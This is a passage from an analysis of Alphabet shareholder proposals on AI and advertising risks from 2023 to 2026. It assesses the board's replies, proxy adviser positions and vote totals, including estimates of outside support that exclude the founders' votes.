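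SHARE's most useful question was whether the board had known about the February 2025 change to the AI Principles. Alphabet could answer it briefly by saying which directors reviewed the revision and whether they did so before Google published it. A fuller answer would require something like the independent assessment of the Audit Committee that investors proposed in 2023. Under that proposal, as posted by the Investor Alliance for Human Rights (2023), the assessor would have examined how well the committee oversaw risks to public well-being "above and beyond legal compliance", and Alphabet could have omitted confidential material.

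### Do existing reports contain what the investors asked for?

The table matches the main requests with the closest documents that Alphabet already produces, judged by how the company and the proponents describe them.

| Request | Closest existing source | Does it answer the request? |
|---|---|---|
| Risks to Alphabet's finances and operations | Risk warnings in the annual report | Largely |
| Risks to the public | Risk assessments under the EU's Digital Services Act; report under the EU's disinformation code | In part, mainly for Europe |
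| What Alphabet is doing about them | Yearly Responsible AI Progress Report; the board's own replies | Largely |
| How well those steps work | Model cards and technical reports; since November 2025, a published set of accuracy tests | In part |
| Independent assessment of advertising | Yearly Ads Safety Report | No |

The board's case is strongest on the first and third rows of the table, risks to the company and remedies. In its 2025 letter, SHARE quoted Alphabet's warning to investors that its AI tools "may negatively affect human rights, privacy, employment, or other social concerns", leading to lawsuits and damage to the brand. SHARE used the warning as evidence that the danger was real, but it also shows that Alphabet had already disclosed the risks, so a report that only listed them again would be of little use.

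On misinformation, Open MIC accepted that Alphabet had guardrails, but argued that nobody outside the company could judge how "well-placed and sturdy" they were without knowing what Alphabet measured and what it found. It wanted Alphabet to measure its generative AI against its own standards and publish the results every year. This is a good reply to the board's 2024 statement, which listed safeguards but gave no results. Open MIC then overstated its case when it warned of the risks of developing AI without risk assessments or "other policy guardrails in place", since it had just acknowledged that Alphabet had guardrails.

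Alphabet could cite more work by 2026, when Vancity Investment Management asked for an outside assessment of further steps against AI falsehoods. In reply, Alphabet pointed to its November 2025 publication of the FACTS Leaderboard, a set of methods for testing how factual language models are. It also said that one of its testing teams had completed more than 350 exercises in 2025 to try to provoke bad outputs from its models, and that it worked with independent evaluators such as Apollo Research.

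The accuracy tests come closest to what Arjuna and Open MIC wanted. The number of exercises is less informative because it measures how much Google tested, not how often its products failed. Vancity had cited a finding by NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of information, that Gemini repeated false claims nearly 17% of the time. The board neither disputed this figure nor gave one of its own. Test results for successive models, together with error rates from ordinary use, would do much to settle the matter.

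The National Legal and Policy Center (NLPC) was less successful in answering the board on training data. Alphabet had said that it keeps an auditable record of where its AI data comes from and lets publishers opt out of training. NLPC's 11-page letter, *The case to vote FOR Proposal Number 11* (2025), addressed neither point. It discussed other technology companies for several pages and described older privacy cases, including Street View cars capturing data from private Wi-Fi networks and a $391.5 million settlement over location tracking. These cases give reasons to distrust Alphabet with personal data, but they are weak evidence of whether its current controls on AI data work.

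NLPC raised one problem that the board's safeguards do not solve. It wrote that Google trains Gemini on material from its own services, such as videos that people upload to YouTube, and that a change to its privacy policy allowed it to train AI on publicly available information from the web. The opt-out the board described is for website publishers, so it does not help someone whose photographs appear on another person's site. At the 2025 meeting, NLPC (2025) summed up its request as a yearly report on the risks of improper data sourcing, the controls against them, and the measures of whether those controls work. Alphabet had described several controls but had not reported any results from them.

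The record of data sources could supply much of what is missing. Alphabet called it auditable but did not say that anyone outside the company had audited it. In Alphabet's *2025 Proxy Statement* (2025), the board wrote of "ensuring transparency and accountability" through the record. When NLPC repeated its request in 2026, the board changed "ensuring" to "enhancing", a slightly weaker but more realistic claim, since keeping a record cannot guarantee that a company uses data properly. An outside audit of a sample of the record, with a published summary, would show whether Google had permission or another legal basis for using the data.

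The gap between the request and the published reports is widest on advertising. In reply to SHARE, the board pointed to policies, an internal human rights team and the Ads Safety Report, all of them Google's own work, but did not claim that anyone had done the study SHARE wanted. The European risk assessments may cover some of the same ground, since Alphabet noted in 2026 that they consider fundamental rights.

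SHARE's best evidence was about whether Google follows its own rules. The board had cited long-standing policies against personalising ads by sensitive categories. But in February 2025, Wired reported that advertisers could use Display & Video 360, one of Google's advertising platforms, to reach lists of people thought to have chronic illnesses or financial difficulties. In August 2024, the Financial Times had reported that Google ran a campaign aimed at YouTube users aged 13 to 17, against its stated policy. Google opened an internal investigation, and the campaign ended. SHARE took the YouTube case as a sign that Google's checks may be inadequate. The case also shows that Google acts on a violation once it is exposed, but an independent assessment is meant to find such problems before they become public.

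Other parts of SHARE's letter were weaker. Some of its evidence of racial bias in Google's ads dated from 2013, and its discussion of legal risk included antitrust lawsuits, which have little to do with human rights. Its examples from other companies were better. In 2023, Twitch, the video platform owned by Amazon, published a human rights impact assessment, and Microsoft published one on cloud and AI technology at its shareholders' request. Meta had commissioned several. These examples and Google's own 2019 assessment of celebrity recognition make it hard to argue that such a study is impractical, although Google's advertising business is far larger than most of the products assessed.

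Another co-filer, the Danish pension fund AkademikerPension, based its argument on the UN Guiding Principles. In *Alphabet 2025 Annual Meeting of Stockholders Statement on Proposal Number 12*, its chief investment officer, Schelde (2025), called a human rights impact assessment "the first step" in the checks that these principles require of companies. This argument is persuasive up to a point, since Google has endorsed the Guiding Principles and its advertising reaches billions of people. But the Guiding Principles let a company use its own experts or outside ones, so Alphabet could comply without the independent study that SHARE wanted. Shareholders have seen little of the internal work, however, which makes the board's position harder to defend.

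Private discussion did not resolve the disagreement either. According to SHARE, the proponents met Alphabet three times over a 2022 proposal on FLoC, a tracking system that Google later abandoned, but Alphabet declined to meet them about the broader proposals in 2023 and 2024. In December 2024 they joined more than 30 institutional investors, who together managed over $1.5 trillion, in sending Alphabet a letter. Alphabet replied that it was "unable to accommodate" a meeting at the time. A few months later it told shareholders that it "proactively" engages with them on subjects including human rights and responsible AI.

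Even without commissioning a full assessment, Alphabet could publish the human rights review of one major advertising product. Performance Max, which uses AI to place ads across Google's services, would be a good choice because SHARE had asked what checks Google made before updating it in early 2025. If the review was thorough, publishing it would give the board much better evidence that an outside study is unnecessary.

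## How shareholders voted and what the totals show

None of the nine proposals won more than 19% of the vote, but those totals include the large block of votes held by Google's two founders. Excluding the founders' votes, support for SHARE's proposed study of advertising was roughly 45% in 2023, 46% in 2024 and 36% in 2025.

### The totals

The figures come from Alphabet's *2023 Annual Meeting of Stockholders* (2023), *Form 8-K* (2024) and *Form 8-K* (2025). US companies file 8-Ks with the SEC to report important events. Votes are in millions.

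| Year | No. | Subject | For | Against | Abstain | For, as % of for and against | For, as % with abstentions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 11 | Advertising assessment | 2,281.4 | 10,380.6 | 169.7 | 18.02 | 17.78 |
| 2023 | 12 | Algorithm disclosures | 2,177.8 | 10,618.5 | 35.4 | 17.02 | 16.97 |
| 2024 | 11 | AI in committee charter | 934.9 | 11,693.3 | 24.3 | 7.40 | 7.39 |
| 2024 | 12 | AI misinformation | 2,222.5 | 10,395.8 | 34.2 | 17.61 | 17.57 |
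| 2024 | 13 | Advertising assessment | 2,342.3 | 10,275.9 | 34.3 | 18.56 | 18.51 |
| 2025 | 9 | Conflict-affected areas | 562.1 | 11,908.9 | 44.7 | 4.51 | 4.49 |
| 2025 | 10 | Religious and political bias | 57.1 | 12,419.4 | 39.2 | 0.46 | 0.46 |
| 2025 | 11 | Data used in AI | 1,540.8 | 10,905.3 | 69.5 | 12.38 | 12.31 |
| 2025 | 12 | Advertising assessment | 1,783.6 | 10,696.1 | 35.8 | 14.29 | 14.25 |

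Abstentions count as votes against, so the percentage in the last column determines whether a proposal passes. Investors often quote the other percentage, which ignores abstentions. The two differ most for 2023 Proposal 11, which drew 170 million abstentions, nearly five times as many as Proposal 12 at the same meeting. Including those abstentions in the total lowers support from 18.02% to 17.78%. For the other eight proposals, the difference is less than a tenth of a percentage point.

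The 2025 proposal on preloading AI apps in Android received 342 votes for and 12.5 billion against. These totals are almost useless for judging the proposal's popularity, because the executives holding other shareholders' proxies had planned to vote those proxies against it.

### Support without the founders

Alphabet does not publish voting results by share class, so any figure for independent support is an estimate. The simplest method is to assume that the founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, voted all their shares as the board recommended, and subtract their votes from the totals.

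On 4 April 2023, the date that determined who could vote, Page owned 389,051,160 Class B shares and Brin owned 368,712,520, according to Alphabet's ownership table. At ten votes a share, they had 7,577,636,800 votes between them, about 51% of the total. For 2023 Proposal 11, the calculation is:

1. Subtract the founders' votes from the votes against: 10,380,637,459 − 7,577,636,800 = 2,803,000,659.
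2. Add the votes for: 2,803,000,659 + 2,281,438,520 = 5,084,439,179.
3. Divide the votes for by this new total: 2,281,438,520 ÷ 5,084,439,179 = 44.9%.

Counting abstentions as well would make it 43.4%.

The main assumption is fairly safe because all other shareholders together had only about 7.2 billion votes, so more than 3 billion of the 10.4 billion votes against must have come from the founders. Deciding who else counts as an insider is harder, and the result depends heavily on that choice.

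| Votes left out (all assumed to be against) | Votes removed, millions | Votes against that remain, millions | Estimated support |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 10,380.6 | 18.0% |
| Page and Brin | 7,577.6 | 2,803.0 | 44.9% |
| All directors and executive officers | 7,806.9 | 2,573.7 | 47.0% |
| All Class B shares | 8,827.0 | 1,553.6 | 59.5% |

The figure in the last row is probably too high. At the same meeting, shareholders voted on a proposal to give every share equal voting rights. If all Class B holders had voted against it, 99% of the remaining votes would have been in favour, which is hard to believe of millions of separate investors. More likely, some Class B holders outside the board did not vote, or did not vote with the board.

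In its 2025 letter, SHARE put support for its proposal at 47.30% of "Class A shareholders" in 2023 and 48.1% in 2024, without explaining how it calculated these figures. In Proxy Preview, a SHARE director rounded them to "nearly 50%" of independent shareholders. The 2023 figure is very close to the estimate that excludes directors and executive officers, so SHARE probably used a similar method. "Class A shareholders" is imprecise, since nobody outside Alphabet can separate the Class A votes from those of the smaller Class B holders. But SHARE is right that shareholders other than the founders and the board were close to evenly split.

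The founders' holdings changed little, so the same method gives rough estimates for later years. Without Page and Brin's votes, support was about 46% in 2024 and 36% in 2025. Even without any Class B votes, support in 2025 was only about 45%. A majority of outside votes may have favoured the advertising assessment in 2023, but almost certainly did not in 2025.

The founders alone could also defeat the proposal. Even if every other vote represented at the 2023 meeting, including the abstentions, had gone to SHARE's proposal, it would have received only 41%.

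### The board's defence of the share structure

The equal voting proposal won more support than any of the AI proposals. Counting only votes for and against, it received 30.8% in 2023, 31.3% in 2024 and 30.7% in 2025. Removing the founders' votes from the 2023 result gives about 75% support.

The board has opposed equal voting, arguing that the present structure gives Alphabet strategic flexibility and that shareholders have other safeguards, according to *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* (2026), an analysis on the website of a company that sells data from SEC filings. In its 2023 proxy statement, Alphabet listed protections such as an independent chair, yearly elections for all directors, and fully independent audit, pay and nominating committees.

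The argument from flexibility has some force. Founders who cannot lose a vote can spend heavily on research for years before it earns a return, and everyone who bought Class A shares could have known the terms. The safeguards are less convincing, because the founders' votes also elect the directors. Under this structure, the board can ignore a near-even split among outside shareholders on the AI proposals without risking defeat.

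### Proxy advisers and large investors

Many institutions take voting advice from proxy advisers. The two dominant firms, ISS and Glass Lewis, both recommended voting for SHARE's advertising proposal in 2023 and 2024. In a press release before the 2023 meeting, SHARE named large investors that had publicly promised their support: the Californian public pension funds CalPERS and CalSTRS, New York City's pension funds, and Norges Bank, which manages Norway's sovereign wealth fund.

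In 2025 Glass Lewis supported two of the four AI proposals. Glass Lewis' *Proxy Paper* (2025) backed the National Legal and Policy Center's Proposal 11 because more disclosure would help shareholders understand how Alphabet manages AI risks. It backed SHARE's Proposal 12 because an independent review of human rights in advertising "could benefit shareholders". Neither reason required Glass Lewis to conclude that Alphabet had done anything wrong. Glass Lewis opposed the other two, Zevin's Proposal 9 on conflict-affected areas and Inspire's Proposal 10 on bias.

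Glass Lewis opposed Zevin's proposal even though it took much of Zevin's concern seriously. It described at length the controversy over Google's Project Nimbus contract with Israel. It cited a New York Times report that, before the deal, Google's lawyers, policy staff and outside consultants had warned that its cloud services could be linked to human rights violations. Consultants had also suggested not selling AI tools to the Israeli military. Google has said that Nimbus is not directed at sensitive military work related to weapons or intelligence. But Glass Lewis starts from the view that directors usually know more than shareholders and, without a suspicion of illegal or unethical conduct, will act in shareholders' interests. Even when a proposal raises a serious problem, Glass Lewis asks whether the proposal would clearly protect or increase the value of their shares.

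Some smaller investors declared their votes in a database run by the Principles for Responsible Investment (PRI), a UN-supported investor network. For four of the proposals, every investor listed was in favour, but investors who join such a network and announce their votes are not typical of shareholders in general.

The investors' reasons were mostly about information and financial risk. In PRI's *Improving Algorithmic Systems Disclosures at Google Inc. (Alphabet Inc.)*, the fund manager Anima supported Trillium's 2023 proposal because Alphabet had faced scrutiny over biased algorithms and more reporting would help shareholders judge its progress. Anima gave a similar reason for backing SHARE's 2025 proposal in PRI's *Report on Human Rights Impact of AI Driven Advertising Practices*. In PRI's *AI impact on Human Rights Assessment at Google Inc. (Alphabet Inc.)*, the fund manager EdenTree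 wrote that human rights mattered particularly in advertising because it was Alphabet's main source of revenue.

Two of the entries suggest that investors don't always write a new argument for each vote. Whitley Asset Management's reason for supporting SHARE's proposal in 2024 is identical to the one Glass Lewis printed in 2025, so Whitley probably took it from Glass Lewis's 2024 advice. In its entry for Arjuna's proposal in PRI's *Report on Generative AI Misinformation/Disinformation Risks*, EdenTree praises the proposal for formalising the Audit Committee's oversight of AI, but that was Trillium's proposal.

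### Why some proposals did better than others

Investors were much more willing to ask for information than to change how the board works. In 2024, Trillium's proposal to amend the committee charter won 7.4% of the vote, less than half the support that Arjuna's and SHARE's proposals each received at the same meeting. The 2023 proposal for an independent assessment of the Audit Committee won 8.4%. Shareholders may see a report as a small request and a charter change as interference with the directors' job, although Trillium's amendment would have required very little of Alphabet.

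The proponent's politics seem to have mattered less than the proposal's text. Of the two conservative proponents in 2025, the National Legal and Policy Center won 12.4% and Inspire 0.46%. The Center's request was very similar to Arjuna's, and an investor of any political view could support it. Inspire's request was harder to separate from its politics, and its result was close to the 0.48% won by a separate 2025 proposal to end Alphabet's participation in the Human Rights Campaign's index of LGBTQ workplace policies.

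The dispute over Israel probably contributed to the 4.5% vote for Zevin's proposal. The Anti-Defamation League, a Jewish civil rights organisation, and JLens, a Jewish investor network, publicly urged shareholders to reject the proposal, which they described as a veiled boycott campaign with a disproportionate focus on Israel. Zevin published a reply. Only one of its five examples was about Israel, but a fund manager that wanted to avoid the controversy could do so by voting with the board.

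The two 2025 proposals that Glass Lewis supported also did better than the two it opposed, winning 12.4% and 14.3% compared with 4.5% and 0.5%. Its advice probably moved some votes, but four proposals are too few to show how many. Advisers and investors may have reached the same conclusions independently.

### Why support for the advertising study fell in 2025

SHARE's proposal lost 559 million votes between 2024 and 2025, almost a quarter of its support, even though the number of investors filing it grew from three to eleven. The request was nearly the same, Glass Lewis still supported it, and SHARE had new evidence from the press about Google breaking its own advertising rules.

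Changes in share ownership are also an unlikely explanation. Votes for the equal voting proposal fell by only 3% over the same year, so most of the shareholders willing to oppose the board still held shares. But votes for a report on children's online safety fell by 35%, from 1,789 million to 1,162 million. This suggests investors had become less willing to support social proposals in general, and that SHARE's loss had little to do with advertising.

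It is unclear which investors changed their minds. Large fund managers are the obvious candidates because they hold so many Class A shares. In 2023 Vanguard held 482 million and BlackRock 416 million, so a change by either alone would probably not explain the whole fall.

A change in ISS's advice could also have had a large effect. Before the 2023 vote, SHARE advertised the support of both proxy advisers, ISS and Glass Lewis. *Alphabet urged to address AI-related risks of targeted ads* (2025), which SHARE issued two days before the 2025 meeting, mentions neither. SHARE could have had other reasons for leaving them out, since it omitted Glass Lewis despite still having its support.

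### The votes of June 2026

At the meeting on 5 June 2026, shareholders rejected four more AI-related proposals similar to earlier ones. The 2026 figures come from *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting*, and all percentages in the table include abstentions.

| Subject | Earlier result | 2026 result | 2026 votes for, millions | 2026 votes against, millions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customers' use of Google's cloud and AI | 4.49% (2025) | 6.01% (Proposal 11) | 744 | 11,588 |
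| Board oversight of AI | 7.39% (2024) | 3.73% (Proposal 12) | 461 | 11,863 |
| AI misinformation | 17.57% (2024) | 9.26% (Proposal 13) | 1,146 | 11,180 |
| Data used in AI | 12.31% (2025) | 12.21% (Proposal 14) | 1,511 | 10,807 |

SHARE's proposal on AI oversight won half as much support as Trillium's version two years before, although Alphabet had since removed human rights from the Audit Committee's charter. The result again suggests that most shareholders do not want to write the board's charters for it. Support for the misinformation proposal also fell by about half, which fits the wider decline in support for social proposals, but support for the data proposal barely changed.

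Only Zevin gained support. Zevin Asset Management (2026) described its new proposal as a request for a report on risks from gaps in Alphabet's policies and oversight of customer and user data in Google Services and Google Cloud. *World's largest sovereign wealth fund backs push for Google oversight* (Nolan, 2026) reports that investors wanted to know whether Google can see how governments use its technology, and whether it would intervene if it found misuse. They considered these questions more urgent because Google had weakened its AI Principles in 2025.

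Zevin led a coalition of more than 40 investors who managed $1.15 trillion, but Nolan reported that they directly held only about $2.2 billion of Alphabet's stock, roughly 0.05% of a company worth $4.4 trillion. Norway's wealth fund was a much bigger shareholder, with about 1.3% of Alphabet's shares in 2025, including non-voting ones. It announced before the meeting that it would vote for Zevin's proposal, against the board's advice. Its support may explain part of Zevin's gain, if it had not already backed the 2025 version.

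None of the four proposals would have won a majority even without any Class B votes. Excluding those votes, the analysis estimates support at 37.6% for the data proposal, 28.6% for misinformation, 18.5% for Zevin's and 11.5% for oversight. The analysis describes its method as conservative, but removing every Class B vote from the opposing side gives the highest estimate of outside support.

The SEC lets companies exclude repeat proposals that received too little support, which may be why SHARE and Zevin made different requests in 2026. After three votes, SHARE's advertising proposal needed 25% to be safe from exclusion but had 14.3%. Zevin's 2025 proposal had missed the 5% required after a first vote. The National Legal and Policy Center's data proposal has had two votes and remains below the 15% it needs, so Alphabet could try to exclude it in 2027 if the federal rule is still in force.
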